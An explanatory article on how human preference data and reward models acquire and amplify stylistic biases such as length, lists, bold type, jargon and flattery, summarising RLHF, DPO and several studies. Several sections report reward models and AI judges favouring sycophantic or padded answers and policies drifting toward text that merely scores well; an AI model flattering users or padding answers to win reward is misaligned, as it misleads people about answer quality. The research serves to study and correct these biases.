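# Stylistic biases in human preference data and reward models

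## How does a choice between two answers train a model?

Preference data, which developers use to tune language models, has a stylistic bias when it favours a way of writing more than the quality of the answers justifies. To produce this data, someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Many thousands of these judgements then steer how a chatbot writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known technique for training on such comparisons, reached a wide public with the release of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

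Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, adds the practical reason that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From a click to a score

Take the prompt "How do I stop my bicycle chain from rusting?" and two answers to it. One is plain:

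> Dry the chain after you ride in the rain, put a drop of oil on each link, and keep the bike indoors.

The other makes the same claims at greater length:

> What a great question, and how nice that you look after your bike!
>
> **Preventing chain rust**
>
> - **Dry it:** Dry the chain after you ride in the rain.
> - **Oil it:** Put a drop of oil on each link.
> - **Store it:** Keep the bike indoors.

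A rater is anyone who compares answers, whether for pay or as a visitor to a public website. Suppose a rater prefers the formatted answer and clicks on it. This creates a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label marking the formatted answer as chosen and the plain one as rejected.

The label contains very little information. Raters often respond on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but developers usually reduce this to a win or a loss before training. The label doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, since a rater who sees two wrong answers can still prefer one of them.

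Developers then train a reward model on a large stock of such pairs. This is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

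The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, calls the rule a useful approximation and not a law of nature. Training fits the scores by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average over the dataset. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the bicycle pair the numbers run as follows.

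| Score of the formatted answer minus score of the plain one | Predicted chance that a rater picks the formatted answer | Loss if the rater did pick it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

A reward model that scores both answers equally predicts that each has a 50% chance of being picked. Each training step on this pair widens the gap in favour of the formatted answer, but each widening reduces the loss by less than the last. Disagreement among raters limits how wide the gap should get. If 73 of 100 raters picked the formatted answer, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1, where the formula predicts 73%.

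The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Whatever the answers have in common therefore cancels out, including, in this pair, every claim about drying, oiling and storage. A reward model can learn from this pair only that a greeting, a heading, bold labels, bullet points or greater length deserves a higher score, and the pair doesn't show which of these it is.

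A win-or-loss label doesn't record how strongly a person preferred one answer, so some developers have tried to add that information back. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap, so that a strongly preferred answer had to outscore the other by more to reach the same loss. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### From a score to a changed model

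The policy is the language model that developers tune to produce high-scoring answers. It normally starts as a model that can already follow instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. With no brake, the policy could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the quantity to maximise becomes

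average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

If the starting model writes the plain bicycle answer 90% of the time and the formatted one 10% of the time, and the formatted answer scores 1 point higher, ideal training would raise the share of formatted answers to 23% with β at 1 and above 99.9% with β at 0.1. Real training runs may not reach these shares, but the arithmetic shows how a preference held by 73% of raters can lead a model to format nearly every answer.

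*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a variant in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The update depends on how far an answer's score is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. So when the answers in a group differ only in style, a small gap in score changes the policy about as much as a large one would.

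Best-of-n is simpler. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change unless developers then train it on the winning answers. The effect on style can still be large. If one answer in ten is formatted and the reward model always scores formatted answers higher, then with n at 16 the user sees a formatted answer about 81% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the sixteen is formatted.

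Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It turns the ideal solution above around: if the best policy follows from the scores, the scores also follow from the policy. The score of an answer equals β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

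−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]),

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ the starting model's. Developers can minimise this directly on the preference pairs. Training on the bicycle pair raises the probability of the formatted answer relative to the plain one, compared with where the two started, and again the claims about the chain play no part in it.

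### Style and content, skew and bias

Style here means the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, layout, tone and wording. Content is what the answer claims. The bicycle pair is artificial because its answers differ in only one of these, which is rare in real pairs. In a sample pair from Lambert's lecture, about why the sky is blue, the chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the air scatters shorter wavelengths more. The rejected answer trails off into "and stuff". The chosen answer both sounds better and tells the reader more, and the label does not show which of these led to the choice.

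Examples meant to illustrate style often differ in content too. The RLHF Book shows the effect of formatting with two answers on how to sleep better, one a single sentence and the other full of headings and lists. The formatted answer also covers morning light, alcohol and when to see a clinician. Someone who preferred it might have wanted the extra advice and not cared about the layout. Hedging also changes content as well as tone, because a word like "probably" weakens the claim.

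A second distinction is between a skew and a stylistic bias. A skew is a statistical association between a feature and being chosen, whatever its cause. For example, a dataset is skewed toward length if the chosen answer is the longer one in 65% of pairs. The longer answers may have included a step that the shorter ones left out, or come from a stronger model that also writes at length, or raters may have taken length as a sign of effort. A stylistic bias is a preference for a style beyond what the quality of the answer, or some stated human standard, justifies, and people disagree about how much preference is justified. Counting choices is enough to establish a skew, but establishing a bias also requires knowing what raters would have chosen with the content held fixed and what they ought to have chosen.

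A reward model has no information about why a rater chose the longer answer. If raters tend to choose longer answers, scoring length higher lowers the model's loss, whether those answers were more thorough or the raters were rushed. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists the factors a single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

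### Who supplies the labels

Paid raters follow written instructions and often work through specialist vendors. Their backgrounds vary. Each comparison in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

Public comparison sites collect votes from any visitor. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar French government site, whose visitors need no account and receive no payment. These voters judge answers to their own questions, without training or instructions on what to value.

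Forum votes are a cheaper source, since an upvoted reply and a less popular one to the same post already form a pair. Wang and colleagues built about 15 million pairs this way from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. AI judges are language models that rate or compare answers in place of people. Developers make pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, by matching each prompt's highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. For some tasks, such as mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without a judge.

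Open data from human raters remain scarce in 2026. Lambert writes in his textbook that no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, while in his lecture he says "very few" do. In the textbook he calls NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the largest recent release of this kind, and in the lecture he calls them the best example. They are small by the standards of language-model training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, reports about 10,000 examples in HelpSteer2 and 40,000 in HelpSteer3.

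The public sites have gathered more votes, but with restrictions on their use. The French site had over 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, but its terms bar developers from training on the answers of proprietary models and some open ones. Arena has released a set of about 140,000 votes, but NVIDIA uses only a "commercially-friendly" part of it.

With so few collections to choose from, the same ones keep turning up. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe training on HelpSteer3, that part of the Arena votes and a synthetic set on safety. Any stylistic tendency in those votes can therefore reach several models at once. (Both projects use a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement where a Bradley-Terry model outputs only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier work that found such models generalise better, but they still learn from the same labels.)

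Cost explains much of the shortage. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, and one by an AI judge less than a cent. A smaller contract with a vendor costs about $500,000, and its default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the results. Human labels also work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that changes its model may have to pay for new labels. Many teams, especially new ones, therefore use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else trained.

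Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about human and AI labels, that human labels are noisier but less biased. The evidence for noise in human labels is fairly good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. That sample is small and concerns how assistants use their memory of a user, but frequent ties also suggest noise, and about 26% of the MultiPref labels that *ResponseRank* analyses are ties.

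Automated checks of preference labels are harder to interpret. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to score the answers in several open datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. In four of the datasets, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, either the label or the reward model could be wrong.

The other half of the rule, that human labels have low bias, is more doubtful for style. Random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a slight, consistent preference for bold headings does not, and it can affect the outcome more when judgements of content are noisier. AI judges have their own biases, including a documented preference for text they generated themselves. Nobody outside the large laboratories knows what proportions of human and AI labels their latest models are trained on, though Lambert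 says those laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

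## Why do human raters favour long, structured, polished answers?

A slight preference for bold headings or extra length survives averaging only if many raters share it, so its cause must be something they have in common. There are five main possible causes. Raters have little time for each comparison. Checking an answer's claims takes work, so they may go by visible signs of effort instead. Familiar prose is easy to read. Instructions often ask for the more helpful answer without defining "helpful". The work itself may also affect how raters feel and what they reward. Most of the evidence relates to several of these causes at once, and nobody has properly tested some of them on raters.

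### Claims that are costly to check

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, and the researchers trained the model on about 60,000 of these choices. The tuned model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 98% of the time on news articles and 71% of the time on Reddit posts.

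Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. An even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the text, did better, at 97% and 89%.

Part of the explanation is that copied sentences are usually true to the source. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. They checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each of two models. The model that copied had 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. This accuracy explains why the model learned to copy, but not why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suggested, without testing it, that raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, because spotting a copied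 sentence is much easier than checking a paraphrase.

OpenAI's next summarisation study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), only partly supports the explanation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their raters much more carefully, but these raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking by hand. On Reddit posts, however, the new raters scored simple copying poorly. The 2019 raters' preference for copying was therefore defensible for news. A shortcut is a more likely explanation for Reddit posts, although the two studies also differed in how they filtered the posts and how long a summary could be.

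Raters often have no source text to compare a chatbot's answer with. If they can't research its claims either, they have to judge it by other signs, such as length, detail and a tidy layout, which all look like effort. A confident tone may influence them in the same way.

### Long wrong answers and short right ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested more directly how raters weigh errors against length. GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. Some answers were correct and some had minor or major factual errors. Others imitated an advanced learner of English, with spelling mistakes, or an intermediate learner, with grammatical mistakes. Each came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

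The main raters were 377 American crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each question, they compared every kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

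| Kind of answer | Rating by crowdworkers | Rating by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 50 words | 921 | 855 |

Based on these ratings, crowdworkers would favour a long answer with about three major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, while experts would favour the short correct answer 69% of the time. Crowdworkers ranked every kind of long answer, including those with errors, above every kind of short one.

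Wu and Aji also report that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than bad grammar did. The evidence for this is weak for human raters. Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors only 10 points above long ungrammatical ones, which is almost no preference, and experts rated the ungrammatical ones 216 points higher.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Nobody needs to look that up, so the effort of checking can't be the only reason crowdworkers let such answers through. A second round of the experiment, in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, also suggests inattention. Crowdworkers still gave short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955) about the same rating for accuracy. If they had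 noticed the errors and forgiven them for the sake of detail, they would have rated the flawed answers lower on accuracy.

Raters may favour long, polished answers because they spend too little time reading them. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. Two long answers total about 200 words, so reading both in that time would mean reading ten words a second. The experts took about two minutes per comparison. But Wu and Aji had also chosen the experts for their education and did not vary time separately, so the effect of haste remains a reasonable guess.

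Experts also preferred longer answers, rating long correct answers 229 points above short correct ones on helpfulness, compared with a gap of 62 among crowdworkers. This preference may not be a bias, since 100 words can hold more useful information than 50, and Wu and Aji note that they had asked raters to judge the level of detail. The crowdworkers' preference for long wrong answers over short correct ones is much harder to justify.

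All these ratings are rough. Experts may have seen a given kind of answer fewer than 30 times, and crowdworkers rated short answers with one minor error above short answers with none, which is almost certainly noise.

### Text that is easy to read

Another proposed cause, from psychology, is that people often judge a text to be true or well made because it is easy to read. If raters do this, they would favour correct grammar, typical wording and a neat layout without meaning to.

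Wu and Aji's experiment included answers in learners' English, which are its closest test of whether raters favour text because it is easy to read. The results give this idea little support. When crowdworkers judged language alone, they rated long correct answers only 45 Elo points above long ungrammatical ones, a 56% preference. Wu and Aji conclude that people have trouble noticing such mistakes. But mistakes that readers hardly notice may not make a text much harder to read, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea.

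There is less evidence about structure, because none of the experiments described so far varied headings, bullet points or bold type. Several of the proposed causes would lead raters to favour headings and lists, since these make a text easier to scan and the effort behind it visible, but this is only a prediction.

### Instructions that leave "better" undefined

Raters may have to choose between a summary that is accurate but leaves out the main point and one that covers everything but gets a name wrong, so they must decide how much each fault matters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes this as a problem even for honest raters, including the researchers themselves. On the four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired raters on 46% of the Reddit summaries. Without clear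 instructions on how to weigh the faults, raters must decide for themselves, and "more information is better" is an easy rule to apply.

OpenAI tried to close this gap in its 2020 study. It says it hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors still had a reason to work quickly, because the researchers kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers. OpenAI's instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. But they gave no fixed rules for trading one quality against another.

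Training brought the raters' judgement close to the researchers'. On the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the tuned models learned to write summaries of the maximum length, 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Haste is unlikely to be the only reason raters prefer length, since these raters were paid by the hour and coached regularly. They may have been following the instructions, which placed conciseness fifth out of six criteria.

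Length accounted for a minority of the gain from human feedback. Raters preferred the summaries of the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to human-written ones 70% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the figure fell to 65%. Since 50% would mean no preference, the model's lead fell from 20 points to 15, a drop of about a quarter. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

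Most of the gain must have come from something other than length, although that could include other features of style. The part due to length isn't all bias either, because, as OpenAI points out, the best balance between brevity and coverage depends on what the summary is for.

A year later, OpenAI gave raters a rule for this balance. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters judged each summary by how well it used its length, so if one had 100 tokens and the other 200, they had to say which made better use of its space. They also had to penalise unnecessary small details. The researchers found that length had an insignificant effect on raters' judgements of quality under these rules.

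Many of the raters had worked on the earlier project, so the change is unlikely to come from hiring raters with different tastes. The change is the best evidence in these studies that raters' preference for length depends on what they think their job is. But the comparison wasn't controlled, since the texts were books instead of Reddit posts, and the models and length limits had also changed. A proper test would give two groups of raters the same summaries and tell only one group about the length budget.

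### Do raters reward politeness?

A common claim is that raters favour politeness, such as the compliment that opens the longer bicycle answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, list polite phrasing among the surface features that a reward model might learn to favour. They examined HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They measured the length, tone and sentiment of the chosen and rejected texts and counted the politeness markers in each.

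Politeness markers were almost equally frequent in chosen and rejected texts. The correlation with being chosen was about −0.007 for politeness and 0.017 for positive sentiment, both close to zero. Chosen texts expressed slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger, but most texts in both groups fell into the same few categories of tone.

Chosen texts were also only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging about 956 characters against 940, a difference of roughly three words. Raters therefore do not favour much longer answers in every dataset.

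The audit is evidence against the claim that preference data in general reward politeness, but it covers only one dataset, from 2022. Oprea and Bâra don't list the markers they counted, and it is unclear how much of each conversation they searched. They say they extracted the assistant's final reply, but the samples they print are whole conversations, in which the chosen and rejected versions are identical until that reply. If they counted markers in whole conversations, the shared text would add the same polite phrases to both sides and could hide a difference in the final reply. The shared text would not affect the difference in average length, because it adds the same amount to both versions.

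A near-zero correlation between politeness and rater preference could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. Raters might like courtesy in an answer about cooking but dislike it in a reply that goes along with a harmful request. And if both answers in most pairs are about equally polite, the dataset provides little evidence of how raters would respond to a rude one. Researchers would have to vary only an answer's politeness to find out.

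### The rater's condition while working

Stress and distress may also change what raters reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, and hold off on advice. The strain might carry over from other work, since vendors may move people between content moderation and comparing answers, or it might come from the comparisons themselves when the prompts concern self-harm, abuse or violence.

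A simple calculation shows why a large workforce wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters in such a state supply 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to pick the validating answer. Support for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. If it started at 50%, a reward model that fits the resulting 53% exactly will score the validating answer about 0.12 higher than the other. Adding more raters in the same proportions leaves the shift at 3 points.

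Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels then carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real values.

They present the idea as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence from people who compare answers. They rely on reports about content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, heavy workloads and little psychological support. It is unknown how many preference raters work in similar conditions.

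*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an older paper, offers some evidence on whether raters' tastes drift. During the project, most batches of work included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model that had no training on human feedback, and raters preferred one to the other at a roughly constant rate. This is mildly reassuring, but those raters had close contact with the researchers and were judging summaries of Reddit posts, so the check would probably have missed a growing taste for emotional validation.

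Even if the hypothesis is right, it wouldn't explain why raters favour long, structured or polished answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effect to be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for neutral requests for information. They assume that ordinary training toward a friendly tone would instead make answers warmer on all topics.

Their planned pilot study would look for this pattern in three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of its training, using 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral. The pilot is meant to test whether their measures of emotional style work, and they acknowledge that it can't show what caused any pattern it finds. Even a clear result would reveal little about human raters, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in that model's preference training. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference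 for validating answers grows with time spent on distressing content. Testing it would require records of individual raters' work, which are not public.

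## How does a reward model exaggerate a rater's tendency?

A rater's preference for length or layout usually appears in a dataset as a modest skew, with the favoured style winning perhaps six pairs in ten. A model tuned on that data can end up using the style almost every time. Some of this exaggeration comes from optimising the model for high reward scores, and would occur even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly. The rest comes from reward models that rely on a style more than raters do, or that reward it where raters would not.

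### From 60% to every time

Suppose each pair in a dataset has a long answer and a short one, raters choose the long one in 60% of pairs, and the reward model learns only this preference for length. The average loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 60%, which takes a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model therefore gives the longer answer a bonus of about 0.41.

The reward model's prediction matches what raters do, so the exaggeration comes from best-of-n, which simply picks the answer with the highest score. If the answers are equally good and the score rises with length, best-of-n picks the longest every time, however small the bonus for length. If raters had chosen the longer answer in only 51% of pairs, the bonus would be 0.04 and best-of-n would still pick the longest.

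As in the bicycle example, reinforcement learning can have nearly the same effect when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak.

Real answers also differ in quality, so the length bonus changes which answer wins only when the two are otherwise close. A short answer still wins if its content scores more than 0.41 higher, meaning that raters would prefer it more than 60% of the time at equal length.

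The bonus would also be 0.41 if raters cared only about information and the more informative answer was longer in 60% of pairs. The model would then give the bonus to padding too. More pairs of the same kind may not help, because many different reward functions can explain the same choices, whatever the sample size (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

### Why shortcuts come first

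Language models can easily detect length, bullet points and bold type. Judging whether a claim about chemistry is correct is harder, because it takes knowledge that changes from one prompt to the next. If an easily detected feature predicts raters' choices in the same direction across thousands of pairs, the model lowers its loss by relying on that feature early in training, before it has learned harder signs of quality. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which neural networks learned simple functions first.

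The shortcut of favouring longer answers fails on the 40% of pairs in the toy dataset where raters chose the short answer, and these exceptions now account for most of the loss. Each exception also pulls harder on the scores than a pair that follows the rule, because the strength of the pull equals the probability that the model gave to the losing answer, which is 0.6 for an exception and 0.4 for the other pairs. The model can reduce the remaining loss by learning what made those short answers better or by memorising the pairs.

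*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found signs of memorisation in two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, in which people compared answers in their own conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets, with each pair of answers included in 20 of them. They measured memorisation as how much better the model predicts a pair when it has been trained on that pair than when it hasn't.

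The reward models tended to predict a preference for the longer or more complex answer without having seen the pair, but they tended to need the pair in their training data to predict a preference for the simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had brief chosen answers, some of them a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs where people preferred an answer that complied with a request, but had to memorise those where people preferred a refusal. A model that memorises exceptions individually can have a low training loss and still favour the longer answer in every new pair.

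These are associations between features and predictions, and Verhoeven and his co-authors don't claim to have found the causes. The estimates are also noisy because each pair had five held-out runs, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

Such a rule can lead a reward model to score a worse answer above a better one. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on HelpSteer3 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, then tested it on RM-Bench, which presents good and bad answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model scored the better answer higher in 74.4% of pairs when the styles matched, in 91.3% when the better answer was more elaborate, and in 41.3% when it was plainer, which is worse than guessing. So the model had learned something about quality, but a difference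 in style often outweighed it. A model twice the size reached 49.8% on these last pairs, which is no better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues also argue that this reliance emerges during training. Their method measures how far the score gap moves when they neutralise the surface features of a chosen answer, and gives less weight to pairs whose gap moves more. Measuring once before training lowered overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while measuring throughout training raised it to 73.1%. This fits their argument but is only indirect evidence, because an untrained reward model's scores, and any weights based on them, are close to arbitrary.

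### Five features, judged by people and by models

To find out whether reward models go beyond human taste, researchers have to show people and models the same controlled pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon, meaning technical terms the reader doesn't need
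- sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user and praise for the question
- vagueness, meaning many broad statements in place of a few specific ones.

There were 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The questions for sycophancy were generated to express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. Those for vagueness were about research on language processing, where a reader needs specifics.

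GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The counterfactual pair consists of the two rewrites, because rewriting also introduces other changes that would make a comparison with the original answer unfair.

Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs that tested length, structure, jargon and sycophancy. Three people voted on each pair, could call a tie, and had to justify their choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required specialist knowledge. The human baseline for vagueness is therefore less independent, since its judges knew what the study was about.

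They compared these votes with the scores of four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets.

| Altered version | How often people preferred it | How often reward models scored it higher, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
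| Vaguer | much less often than the reward models | about 61% |
| More sycophantic | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |

The reward models closely matched people's preferences on structure but not on length. People preferred the shorter version about two times in three, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. The human result doesn't contradict the evidence that raters favour long answers, since longer answers usually contain more and these were mostly padded. The reward models' scores are what we would expect if they had learned to treat length as a sign of content and were then given answers whose extra length added little.

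Exaggeration does not describe the jargon result either. The reward models scored the jargon-heavy version higher slightly less than half the time, so they had no overall preference for it and had not learned how much ordinary readers dislike jargon.

Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and 39.4% across all five features.

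Bharadwaj's team counted any positive score gap as a preference, which exaggerates small preferences. A reward model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split in favour of the long answer would count as preferring it every time. A rate higher than people's is therefore not enough to show that a reward model relies on a feature too much. The counting method does not explain the results for length and jargon, because a model that predicted people's choices correctly would have scored the shorter and plainer versions higher on most pairs.

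Some of the alterations also changed more than style. A vague answer makes different claims from a specific one, and in the researchers' example, the lengthened answer about exercise adds details about jogging and stress hormones. The jargon results also depend on the audience, since GPT-4o wrote one version for technical readers and the other for non-experts, and crowdworkers judged them.

Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed most with the human majority about length and vagueness. They also preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore collect data that favor sycophancy more than human ratings would.

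### Where the reward models' preferences came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The skew toward structure is large enough to explain why a reward model would add a bonus for lists, and the jump from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% on controlled pairs resembles the toy case. But people also preferred structure in about 90% of the controlled pairs, so the 65.5% may understate their preference when all else is equal.

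On the controlled pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, averaged over the five features. So people on average slightly disliked features that the reward model favoured. This difference in sign matters more than the difference in size, which the paper describes as the reward model relying on the features nearly three times as much.

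The researchers changed the training data to test whether it caused the preferences, since correlations alone can't show this. They took pairs from Skywork in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer stayed the same, so only the rejected answer had the feature. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also added some ordinary Arena conversations.

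The average gap between the reward models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. The 3-point fall for length and the rises of 4 to 5 points for structure and sycophancy were well within the margin of error.

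If those rises are real, the added pairs could easily explain them, because they train a reward model to penalize a feature even where it already weighed that feature as people do. When the researchers trained one model against length, jargon and vagueness together, its preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human 33.7%. The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can shift a reward model's preferences considerably, but not that the pressure has gone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can redirect that pressure to another.

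### How little biased data it takes

A small number of pairs can also introduce a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied formats such as bold type, lists, links and emojis. They first compared existing reward models with their training data. One of these models, FsfairX, was trained on 700,000 pairs with labels from mixed sources. To test it, they took 200 answers containing each format, removed the format, and checked which version scored higher.

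The table compares the results with the training data. The middle column shows the share of answers with a given format that were preferred over the other answer in their pair, calculated from the frequencies that Zhang's team reported.

| Format | Share of answers with it that were preferred in the training data | How often FsfairX scored the version with it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 58% | 95.5% |
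| Lists | 58% | 68.5% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 45% | 15% |

For all six formats, the reward model was biased in the same direction as its training data, but more strongly. It scored down emojis and exclamation marks, so training can strengthen a bias against a format as well as a bias toward one. The middle column probably understates the skew that the model learned from, because it also counts pairs in which both answers had the format, and these always split evenly. As before, comparing win rates has the weakness that any positive gap counts as a win, however small.

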